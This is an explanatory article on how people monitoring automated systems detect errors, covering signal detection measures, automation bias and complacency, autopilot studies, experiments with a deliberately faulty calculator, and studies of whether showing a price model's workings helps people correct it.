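# How people monitoring automated systems detect errors, and the shortcuts they use

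## What monitoring involves and how error detection is measured

Automated systems make mistakes, and a common safeguard is a person, called a monitor or supervisor, who checks their outputs and steps in when they are wrong. Pilots watch autopilots, radiologists check the spots that software highlights on a scan, and programmers read code that AI agents have written. Psychologists and engineers have tested how well people do this since the 1960s. Typically, they put a mistake into the output (a planted error), let people work with the machine, and count how many notice. The first experiments used autopilots in flight simulators. Later ones used a model that predicts apartment prices and, in 2026, AI agents that write software.

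The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers, calls the effectiveness of such oversight uncertain and the law's approach "at best, empirically naïve".

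### From looking to acting

Monitoring is a series of steps, and it can fail at any of them. For example, a pilot monitoring an automatic landing approach looks at the instruments with some expectation of what they should show at that height and distance. If a needle is off centre, the pilot has to notice the mismatch and judge whether the autopilot is at fault or a gust of wind caused it. If the autopilot is at fault, the pilot has to switch it off and fly by hand.

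The expectation comes from a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system produces its outputs and when it fails. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an early account by Curry and Gai (1976), who divided the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. They held that people go wrong at any of these stages when their mental model does not match the real system or their information is poor.

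Detection is noticing that an output is wrong, and correction is replacing it with something better. People can detect an error and still fail to correct it. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, some pilots noticed that the autopilot had failed but then switched off the wrong part of it, or switched off all of it when only one part had failed. Conversely, someone who sees a machine's price estimate and writes down a better one has improved on it, perhaps without ever judging it to be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction when it defines human oversight as monitoring combined with intervening. Under its definition, an overseer can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have enough control to take it, which rules out a reviewer who spots errors but has no authority to stop anything.

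Researchers also sort failures by what the machine did. In a machine miss, the system fails to report something that is there. If the monitor misses it too, that is an omission error. A commission error occurs when the system produces a wrong output and the monitor follows it. Acting on a false alarm, in which the system reports something that is not there, is therefore a commission error. A writer using a spell-checker makes an omission error by overlooking a misspelled word it left unmarked, and a commission error by accepting a wrong replacement it proposed. People must search where nothing has drawn their attention to avoid omission errors, but they can avoid commission errors by weighing the system's output against whatever else they can see.

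### Why a catch rate is not enough

The obvious measure of a monitor's performance is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that he or she flags. It is a poor measure on its own, because a reviewer who flags every output catches every error without having to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, describes a monitor's performance with two numbers, the criterion and sensitivity. It assumes that each output leaves the monitor with some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs leave a stronger impression on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The criterion is how strong the impression must be before the monitor calls an output wrong. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups lie, which measures how well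 the monitor tells wrong outputs from right ones, regardless of how readily he or she objects.

Both can be worked out from two rates. H is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags, and F is the share of right outputs that the monitor flags by mistake, the monitor's own false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

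d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, sensitivity d' is 1.53 and the criterion c is 0.51. On a scale where right outputs average 0, wrong outputs average 1.53, and the reviewer flags only outputs above 1.28. This threshold is 0.51 above the neutral point of 0.77, halfway between the two averages, so the reviewer is somewhat reluctant to flag outputs.

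One other reviewer flags 90% of wrong outputs, which looks far better than the reluctant reviewer's 60%, but also flags 40% of right ones. Another flags 60% of wrong outputs, but flags right outputs just as often.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Quick to object | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Guessing | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |

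The reluctant reviewer and the quick one are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and differ only in how much evidence they need before challenging an output. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, the reluctant reviewer would catch 30 errors and wrongly challenge 95 good outputs, while the quick one would catch 45 and wrongly challenge 380. The guesser catches errors at the same rate as the reluctant reviewer but cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones at all.

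Averaging the two kinds of success into one "percent correct" does not solve the problem. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two people who score 84% and 74% on a memory test but have the same d' of 2.0. The lower scorer just says yes more often. Wixted also notes that researchers often test people on only one kind of item and then compute an accuracy score. The equivalent mistake in a monitoring experiment is to show people only wrong outputs. A high catch rate could then mean either that they understood the machine or that they distrusted every output.

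Where should the criterion be? That depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing how well people work with AI, contains the standard rule. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets it out, a monitor does best to object when the impression is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, with

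β = (share right / share wrong) × (value of leaving a right output alone + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

If 5% of outputs are wrong and catches, misses, false alarms and correct acceptances all matter equally, β is 19. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.53 should then flag outputs so rarely that he or she catches only about one error in eight. If catches and misses matter nineteen times as much as the other two outcomes, β drops to 1, and the same reviewer should flag 78% of errors and accept flagging 22% of good outputs. A low catch rate therefore does not prove carelessness. In these terms, a reviewer over-relies on a machine when he or she demands more evidence against it than the stakes justify, and is reflexively suspicious when he or she demands less.

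Experimenters who plant errors usually have to make them more common than they would be in a decent working system, or participants would rarely see one. Monitors who adjust to how often errors occur will object more readily in the laboratory than at work, so their laboratory catch rates will probably overstate how well they detect errors on the job.

The formula for d' assumes that impressions of right and wrong outputs are spread equally widely around their averages. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers need graded confidence ratings to check this, because yes-or-no answers are not enough. A more common problem is having too few errors to count. Someone who catches all of four planted errors has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers often correct for this by adding half a catch to the count and one to the number of errors, which turns four out of four into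 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The correction helps little when each person sees only one planted error, and researchers can then report only the fraction of people who noticed it. When people answer with a number of their own, as in the price-prediction experiments, researchers instead measure how far they move from the machine's figure.

### Shortcuts and biases

A monitor with a good mental model can reason about a suspicious output. For example, if a program has never been given data on an apartment with three bathrooms, the monitor can infer that its price for one may be wrong. Most people usually know less about the system and rely on cues, which are any features of the output, the display or the situation that help them judge whether the output is right. A shortcut, which psychologists call a heuristic, is a simple rule that uses one or a few cues in place of reasoning about how the system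 works. People use shortcuts when they trust a system because it has been right all morning, or doubt an answer because it has far too many digits. Shortcuts are often sensible, but they fail when the cue doesn't reveal the error, for instance when a wrong answer looks as tidy as a right one.

Complacency, automation bias and anchoring are three ways in which a machine can distort a person's check of its output. Suppose software estimates the repair of a damaged car at €4,000, and a claims handler has photographs to check it against. If the handler trusts the software and never opens the photographs, that is complacency, which means checking a system too little because it seems reliable. If the handler opens them, sees damage that plainly does not fit the estimate and approves it anyway, that is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or assuming that nothing is wrong because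 it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. If the handler rejects the estimate and writes €3,600, where a colleague who never saw it would have written €2,500, that is anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate towards it.

In practice, an outsider who sees only the approved claim cannot tell whether the handler failed to look at the evidence or looked and deferred to the system. Signal detection theory can, in principle, help distinguish the two. Failure to look should lower sensitivity, since people cannot use evidence they have not seen, whereas deference should raise the criterion for reporting an error.

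### From the autopilot to a theory of attention

Early studies of pilots showed that error detection depends heavily on the kind of failure. In the 1968 study, Vreuls and colleagues made autopilots fail during simulated final approaches. The autopilot either stopped controlling the aircraft or pushed it slowly off course, at a quarter of a degree per second. By Gawron's account, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped, but only 5 of 216 in which it caused a drift. Without a caution light, they took about 16 seconds on average to detect that the autopilot had stopped and 7 to detect a drift. They missed fewer failures with a warning light. The drift itself is a cue, but when an autopilot stops, the pilot may see no change until the aircraft has wandered off course.

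Researchers next disagreed about whether people are worse at detecting failures when they watch a system than when they control it themselves. In 1977, Ephrath and Curry put 15 professional pilots through simulated landings with no visibility. Some flights were fully automatic, and in others the pilot flew one or both axes by hand. Pilots missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens, at the University of Illinois, found the opposite in a series of experiments on tracking a moving target. People who steered with a joystick noticed changes in the system faster and more accurately than those who watched an automatic controller steer. Kessel and Wickens suspected that the feel of the stick revealed the changes, but removing its resistance did not make detection worse.

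Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps a person detect errors if the control task supplies useful cues and leaves enough spare attention to use them. Gawron finds this plausible, and it fits the experiments, since landing an aircraft blind is harder work than following a target with a joystick. But the explanation was made after the fact to reconcile experiments that differed in many other ways.

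*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) extended the argument from experiments to the design of jobs in industrial plants and on flight decks. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" if the computer decides faster, and on more factors, than a person can, because nobody can then verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear how reliable that assessment is.

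The essay in In-Mind gives a modern numerical example, in which a diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases and the doctor who checks it is right in 80%. If the diagnosis is a plain yes or no and the two err independently, they will disagree in 26% of cases, and the tool will be right in more than two thirds of those. A doctor who overrules the tool at every disagreement therefore makes the final diagnoses less accurate than the tool's alone. The doctor needs a way to identify the disagreements in which the tool is wrong.

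Bainbridge, citing wartime and post-war research on vigilance, held that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit is probably too simple. Stanislaw and Todorov report that when factory inspectors find fewer faulty items late in a shift, it is usually because their criterion has shifted, not because they have lost sensitivity. The inspectors can still tell good items from faulty ones but have become less willing to call an item faulty, which needs a different remedy from a loss of sensitivity.

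An incident soon illustrated her point that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. In 1985 a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, and the autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate, which hid the problem from the crew. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and descended steeply.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated separately. They argued that the two overlap and that attention lies behind both. Experts and novices alike showed them, and training did not easily remove them. The review found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An experiment that gives people a single screen and nothing else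 to do may therefore miss it.

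## Students using a calculator that gives wrong answers

A calculator is one of the simplest automated systems that people monitor. Students have learned every operation it performs and can do many of them in their heads, so giving them a faulty one tests little besides whether they check its answers. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) describes three such experiments with 482 undergraduates at two American universities.

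### The faulty calculator

The students believed they were helping to test a tutoring program. They answered maths questions on a computer, and for some of them a basic calculator appeared on the screen. They could choose whether to use it, and nobody warned them about it. In the first experiment, half of the 240 students had a calculator that worked. For the other half, the researchers programmed the calculator to add 15% to the answer on two of six problems and round the result to a whole number. On the first, 1994 minus 1942, it showed 60 instead of 52. On the second, 6,766 divided by 12, it showed 648 instead of 563.83.

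Some students saw the problems as bare numbers (the abstract version) and others as everyday situations (the concrete version). In the concrete version, the subtraction problem was to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the division problem was to find the price of one credit hour for a student who had paid $6,766 for twelve. For half of the students, the calculator took four seconds to show each answer. The researchers hoped the wait would prompt a rough mental estimate, but it made no measurable difference.

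The second and third experiments raised the calculator's error to 120% above the right answer, because pilot tests with errors of 30%, 60% and 90% had not made students much more suspicious. The researchers also added two problems on which the displayed answer broke a rule of arithmetic. The calculator gave −9 × −7 as −63, and 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot multiply to more than 1. All 242 students in these experiments used the faulty calculator, bringing the total who used it to 362 of the 482.

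LaCour and colleagues measured suspicion in three ways. Students overrode the calculator if they typed in the whole problem, saw the wrong answer and entered the right one. They recalculated if they typed the problem in at least twice. Either behavior counted as suspicion on that problem. A comment box at the end invited any feedback, and the researchers counted the students who wrote that they had doubted the calculator.

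Students who overrode the calculator had detected and corrected the error, while those who recalculated had shown only doubt. Recalculating could not expose the fault, because the calculator repeated the same wrong answer. The measure of suspicion therefore includes students who accepted that answer, such as one who typed the subtraction twice, saw 60 both times and wrote it down. It misses students who felt uneasy but did nothing. Recalculating was not simply a habit, since fewer than 2% of students with a working calculator recalculated the subtraction and none recalculated the division.

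### How many students noticed

The table gives the share of students who showed suspicion, out of those who typed the problem into the calculator.

| Problem | Right answer | Answer shown | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment (with a prize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | | |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | | |
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
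| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Only about one student in five showed suspicion when the calculator gave 60 for the subtraction. In the first experiment, four of the 120 students with a faulty calculator wrote afterwards in the comment box that they had doubted it. Most of those who had overridden it or recalculated therefore did not mention any doubt, perhaps because they thought they had mistyped. With the larger errors, 39% and 44% reported their doubts.

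Press coverage often gave a more striking number. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that 47% of students showed no suspicion on learning that a woman born in 1945 was 114 years old in 1994. The figure seems to come from a misprint, because the paper gives 53 of 96 as 52.21% when it is 55%. By the paper's counts, 39% of calculator users showed no suspicion in the second experiment and 45% in the third. The birth year should be 1942 (the paper uses both), since adding 120% to the age of a woman born in 1945 would give 108. More importantly, half of the students saw only the bare numbers, 1994 minus 1942, with no mention of a woman, so the share who accepted a grandmother aged 114 was probably a good deal lower than 39%.

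### Plausibility as a cue

People can catch a wrong answer by checking it deliberately, for example by estimating the result before they calculate, or by noticing that it looks odd. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated first, so detection depends mostly on whether the answer looks odd. They use the term "passive threshold" for the point at which an answer looks odd enough to attract attention.

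In the concrete version, an answer looks odd when it is implausible in a familiar setting. For example, a grandmother could easily be 60, but hardly anyone lives to 114. A student who uses this cue compares the answer with the usual ages of grandmothers rather than the correct result, so any age from about 45 to 95 will seem plausible. The cue therefore helps students notice absurd answers but not moderate errors, which can do just as much damage in a tax return or a drug dose.

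The effect of the wording supports this account. In the first experiment, where the wrong answers were believable in either version, students were no more suspicious of the concrete problems than of the abstract ones. In the second, the concrete version raised the odds of suspicion about eightfold, and the third also found a large effect. When the researchers analysed all three experiments together, they found that the larger error raised suspicion among students who saw the concrete version but had no measurable effect on those who saw only bare numbers, since 114 is implausible as a grandmother's age but not as a number on its own.

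That comparison has weaknesses. The first experiment took place at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette and the other two at Texas Tech University, so the students differed as well as the errors. Only two of the faulty problems came in both versions, and one of them, the division, aroused little suspicion even with the larger error. LaCour and colleagues attribute this to its difficulty, since few people can divide 6,766 by 12 in their heads. Few students may know what a credit hour costs, so $1,240 might not have looked absurd either. Multiplying back would have exposed the mistake, because twelve hours at that price come to nearly $15,000, more than twice what the student in the problem had paid.

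Students could also have spotted some wrong answers from cues that do not depend on a familiar setting. Double Helix's *Do you trust your calculator too much?*, an article for children, points out that the last digits are enough to rule out 60, since 4 minus 2 is 2. Similarly, the minus sign shows that −63 is the wrong answer to −9 × −7, but 30 of the 72 students who used the calculator for that problem in the second experiment accepted it. Many of them probably knew that two negatives make a positive, because most students seem to have misapplied that rule when simplifying −5.25², a problem for which the calculator worked properly. The minus sign should stay, but they squared 5.25 and gave a positive answer.

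### Numeracy

Students also took a 28-question test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Higher scorers were more likely to show suspicion in all three experiments. Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with about 13% higher odds of suspicion in the second experiment and over 20% higher odds in the other two. Numerate students used the calculator about as readily as everyone else, even for problems as easy as −9 × −7, but were better at noticing when the result was wrong.

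Later work on AI tutors has found a similar advantage for people who know the subject. When Steinbach (2025) gave learners AI-written feedback that contained errors, those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising it as inaccurate. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already believed. This is the plausibility cue again, and it is little help to beginners, who have few beliefs about statistics that a wrong answer could contradict.

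### Paying for accuracy

The third experiment tested whether students had missed the errors because they did not care enough to check. It repeated the second experiment but offered a prize: 12 of the top 15% of performers would each win a $5 gift card. These students averaged 16.6 on the numeracy test, compared with 14.4 in the earlier experiments, and LaCour and colleagues concluded that the prize had made them try harder. But calculator users were not significantly more suspicious, showing suspicion 41% of the time across the four faulty problems, compared with 37% in the second experiment.

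This is not enough evidence to conclude that motivation makes no difference. The researchers compared separate experiments instead of randomly assigning students to a prize or no prize, and the average of 14.4 includes the students from Louisiana. The prize was worth about 50 cents per participant and rewarded good performance in general, rather than catching faulty answers specifically. The statistical estimate is also imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a slight drop in the odds of suspicion to a fourfold rise.

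Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran a stronger test in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and offered some of them advice from a language model that was nearly always wrong. Participants could decline to answer. Some were randomly assigned to earn 10 cents for each right answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, people with money at stake asked for the advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% right instead of 11%. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, the stakes raised accuracy from 7% to 14%. Money made people more careful, but it closed less than half of the gap with people who had no access to the AI, who got about 28% right even without payment.

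Li and colleagues also paid a small bonus, for reporting problems with a chatbot's answers. Their 177 participants had a textbook, a search engine and a report button under every answer. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that they still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The study had no unpaid group, so it is unclear whether the bonus helped. But the result does show that a reward and the means to check answers are not enough, and that people also need some sign of which answers to doubt.

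### Whether the students were wrong to trust it

Calculators almost never make arithmetic mistakes. The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* argues that the students had no reason to suspect one and lost nothing by being fooled, and that people cannot spend their time deciding whether to trust every tool they use. Signal detection theory supports this argument. In the first experiment, 21% of calculator users challenged the wrong subtraction, and about 2% of students with a working calculator recalculated the right one. If we treat these figures as a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, sensitivity is about 1.3 and the criterion is about 1.5. They fit those terms only roughly, because a student can override only a wrong answer. The students needed a lot of evidence before they objected, which is sensible when errors are this rare and a miss does no more harm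 than a false alarm.

LaCour and colleagues reasonably reply that the planted errors stand in for mistakes people make themselves. Someone who types 1932 instead of 1942 gets 62, which is as wrong as 60 and just as believable for a grandmother. Such slips are much more common than broken calculators, and retyping the sum takes only a few seconds, so little time is lost if the answer was right. On this view, the students did check too little. But the experiment was harsher than real life in one respect. Retyping usually corrects a slip, whereas here it produced the same wrong number, which gave a careful student good reason to believe it.

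Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments independently. The conference poster *Undergraduates' Uncritical Calculator Usage Is Mitigated By Concrete Problem Presentation* (LaCour, Martis and Davis, 2019) reports similar findings from 360 students, but it seems to describe the same three experiments. The closest later studies gave students an AI's work and told them to judge it. *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026) showed 38 engineering students four solutions to physics problems, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions and 21% of the right ones, which puts their criterion at about −0.3, a bias towards rejecting solutions. The problems were too different from the calculator sums to compare sensitivity, but the change in criterion is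 what one would expect when checking is the task. The low catch rates with the calculator therefore measure how often students check unprompted more than how well they could have done if asked.

Telling people to look for errors does not help those who cannot do the problem themselves. In *VArsity* (2025), a study of a power-engineering course, 30 students had to find three errors in a solution by ChatGPT. Eleven found all three and seven found none. One student first worked through the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and did not know how to proceed.

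## Predicting apartment prices with a model whose workings are shown or concealed

The students with the faulty calculator knew how to do every sum it did, but people who supervise a statistical model usually don't know how to do its calculations. A popular remedy is transparency, or showing people how the system computes its output, which is meant to help them accept sound answers and object to unsound ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. The first two gave participants the same price predictions and varied only how the model was presented.

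### One set of prices, four presentations

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for. They saw eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most participants also had help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number (its coefficient) and adds the results. The researchers fitted the model to real sales from 2013 to 2015, and it explained 82% of the variation in prices.

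In Experiment 1, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people in the United States to five groups of about 250. They recruited the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Four of the groups had a model, in a two-by-two design. The model used either bathrooms and square footage alone or all eight features, and it was shown either with its coefficients or as a black box, which gave a price but no calculation. The fifth group had no model.

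To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and square footage, and chose ordinary apartments for which the two predictions agreed when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the four groups on those apartments therefore comes from how the model was presented.

Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each estimate. They then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. For each of these, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and rated their confidence in it, and finally gave their own price. Participants received a flat $2.50, regardless of accuracy.

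Let m be the model's price, u_m the participant's guess at the model's price, u_a the participant's own price for the apartment, and a the price it actually sold for. The researchers then calculated:

simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

prediction error = |a − u_a|

Simulation error measures how well a person understands the model, since someone who understands it should be able to predict its output. Deviation measures how closely people follow the model. On ordinary apartments a small deviation was desirable, because the model was more accurate than the participants. A larger deviation is better when the model badly overprices an apartment, because it then shows how much people corrected the model's mistake.

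### The apartment with three bathrooms

LaCour and colleagues planted errors by altering the calculator's answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left the output alone and instead looked for apartments on which a reasonable formula would fail. The two-feature model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This works fairly well for ordinary homes, where a second bathroom usually goes with more bedrooms. But the formula adds $350,000 per bathroom however many bedrooms there are, so the researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000, giving a price of $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. The same apartment with one bathroom would come to $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms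 even though they leave less room for everything else.

The eight-feature model includes bedrooms, but it adds their effect separately, so it cannot adjust for how unusual three bathrooms are in a one-bedroom home. It predicted a price of $1,475,960, which also rounds to $1.5 million.

Apartment 12 was never sold, so it has no true price for comparison. The researchers were confident that $1.5 million was too high, and their data support this: the most expensive of the eight real one-bedroom apartments used across the four experiments sold for $1.17 million. Apartment 11, one of those eight, had two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.2 million and the eight-feature model at $1.1 million. Apartments 11 and 12 always came last, so that a glaring mistake would not put people off the model for the rest of the test.

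People who saw the coefficients had all the information they needed to find the flaw. The researchers had used the same information to design apartment 12, and they say finding such a case would have been harder with a black-box model.

### Predicting the model and following it

Experiment 2 repeated the test with 750 new people. To check whether New York's unusual prices had caused the results, it divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to the American median. The version published in 2021 gives the following averages for the ten ordinary apartments.

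| | Two features, shown | Two features, concealed | Eight features, shown | Eight features, concealed | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation error, Experiment 1 | $132,000 | $206,000 | $261,000 | $239,000 | |
| Simulation error, Experiment 2 | $12,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 | $22,000 | |
| Deviation, Experiment 1 | $155,000 | $144,000 | $164,000 | $151,000 | |
| Deviation, Experiment 2 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | |
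| Prediction error, Experiment 1 | $233,000 | $232,000 | $248,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |
| Prediction error, Experiment 2 | $22,000 | $23,000 | $26,000 | $23,000 | $31,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, but they were still off by $132,000 on average. The formula needs only two multiplications and a subtraction, and anyone who worked it out would have been within $50,000 of the rounded figure, so many people must have been estimating instead of calculating. People who saw all eight coefficients predicted the model's output less accurately than those who saw only its prices.

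*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) also found that people did better on tests of understanding with transparent models than with black boxes that came with explanations generated afterwards. Those explanations led people to overestimate how well they could interpret the system's decisions.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had also predicted that people would follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the concealed eight-feature one, but they did not. In Experiment 1, people's estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 with the visible model and $151,000 with the concealed one. The visible model is unlikely to have brought people closer to its prices by more than about $10,000. People who used it expressed slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not recur in Experiment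 2.

On the ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's price every time. The model was wrong by about $180,000 on average, compared with $232,000 to $248,000 for people who had its help and $331,000 for people who did not.

A later study that paid a bonus for accuracy had a similar result, so the flat fee may not be why people made so little use of the coefficients. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and paid them up to £5 for accuracy. Participants could use a model that was off by 80 bicycles on average. Some saw charts of how each feature raised or lowered its prediction, and others weren't shown how it worked. Most participants had to decide before they started whether to use the model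 at all.

The charts made no significant difference to how many people chose the model or how accurate they were, but permission to adjust its predictions made people more willing to use it. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had seen its predictions, which Bohlen and colleagues take as a sign that people can find and fix a model's weaknesses. Some of the 68 were presumably lucky, since each person made only 20 predictions. The study supports the finding that transparency does little to make people follow a model, but because it had no planted error, it cannot show how transparency affects whether people correct a large mistake.

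### Correcting the three-bathroom price

In Experiment 1, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected, though they did not formally predict, that people who saw the model's coefficients would best correct its price for apartment 12. All four groups priced the apartment below the model's $1.5 million, but the people who could see why that price was wrong moved away from it least. The two groups with visible workings gave average prices of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, while the two with a black box gave $1.36 million and $1.25 million. The researchers predicted this result in advance for Experiment 2 and found it again.

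The effect was not large. Judging from the reported test statistics, deviation differed between visible and concealed workings by about a fifth of a standard deviation in Experiment 1 and a third in Experiment 2. The result also comes from a single three-bathroom apartment. Experiment 2 tested new people on the same apartment, so it provides little evidence about whether other kinds of error would produce the same pattern.

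The results for apartment 11 were less clear. In Experiment 1, the four groups with a model did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model's predicted price (p = 0.38). In Experiment 2, the difference between visible and concealed workings was also not significant (p = 0.07). The researchers suggest that two bathrooms may not have been odd enough. But apartment 11 had a real sale price, and in both experiments the predictions of people who had seen the workings were further from it.

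These results can both be true because deviation is the same whether an estimate is above or below the model's price. If the model's price is $1.2 million, estimates of $1 million and $1.4 million deviate equally, but $1.4 million is much further from the true price of $649,000. Some of the people who saw the model's workings probably went above its price, which counts as correction under this measure. The null result on apartment 11 is therefore weak evidence that transparency did no harm there.

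The model reduced errors on ordinary apartments by almost $100,000, but people with no model came closest to the sale price of apartment 11, which was unusual. Those with a model improved on its estimate but did not adjust it far enough, and they also gave higher prices for apartment 12 than people without one. The researchers suspect that people anchored on the model's estimates.

The published paper describes this as a test of whether people "detect and correct" the model's mistakes, but the participants' price estimates measure only correction. Someone who thought the model's prediction of $1.5 million was absurd but cautiously wrote down $1.4 million would count as having barely corrected it.

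### Information overload

Seeing the model's calculation makes people worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that the coefficients distract people from the apartment itself. People with a black-box model have only the apartment to study, but those busy multiplying and adding may not notice that a one-bedroom home has three bathrooms.

Their main support from these two experiments comes from the group that saw all eight coefficients, and so had the most to read. On ordinary apartments, this group had the largest simulation error, deviation and prediction error in both experiments. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and they acknowledge another possible explanation. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, to compensate for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and people may have taken this for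 a mistake and trusted the model less.

People who saw the model's workings also strayed slightly further from its predictions on the ordinary apartments (p = 0.016 in Experiment 1 and 0.07 in Experiment 2) and stayed closer only on the absurd one. If seeing the workings had simply made them trust the model more, they would have stayed closer on every apartment. The pattern looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a stricter criterion, as one would expect if they had not taken in the apartment's details.

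But if the quantity of information were the whole problem, showing eight coefficients should have hurt correction on apartment 12 much more than showing two. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on correction, and they used only the two-feature model when they followed up the result. That model gives people only two coefficients and a subtraction to read. Perhaps any visible calculation draws attention away from the apartment, which would be distraction more than overload.

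As a rival explanation, the researchers suggest that people anchored on their earlier guess at the model's price, which was still on the screen while they decided on their own. Those who knew the two-feature formula could work out that it would give a high price for apartment 12, so the number on their screen was high. People with a black box tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the apartment's oddity. That assumption was wrong, but it gave them a lower and more sensible anchor. Experiments 1 and 2 cannot separate this explanation from distraction. The researchers proposed both explanations only after a third experiment, designed for another purpose, did not show the same effect. They then designed a fourth to test them.

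On either explanation, knowing more about the model did not make people better at catching its error. The participants who understood the formula best, as measured by how well they predicted its output, were among the worst at correcting it. To find the error from the formula, a participant would have had to ask when $350,000 per bathroom is a bad rule, and nothing in the task prompted that question. The black-box groups could rely on the simpler cue that the apartment looked odd for the price.

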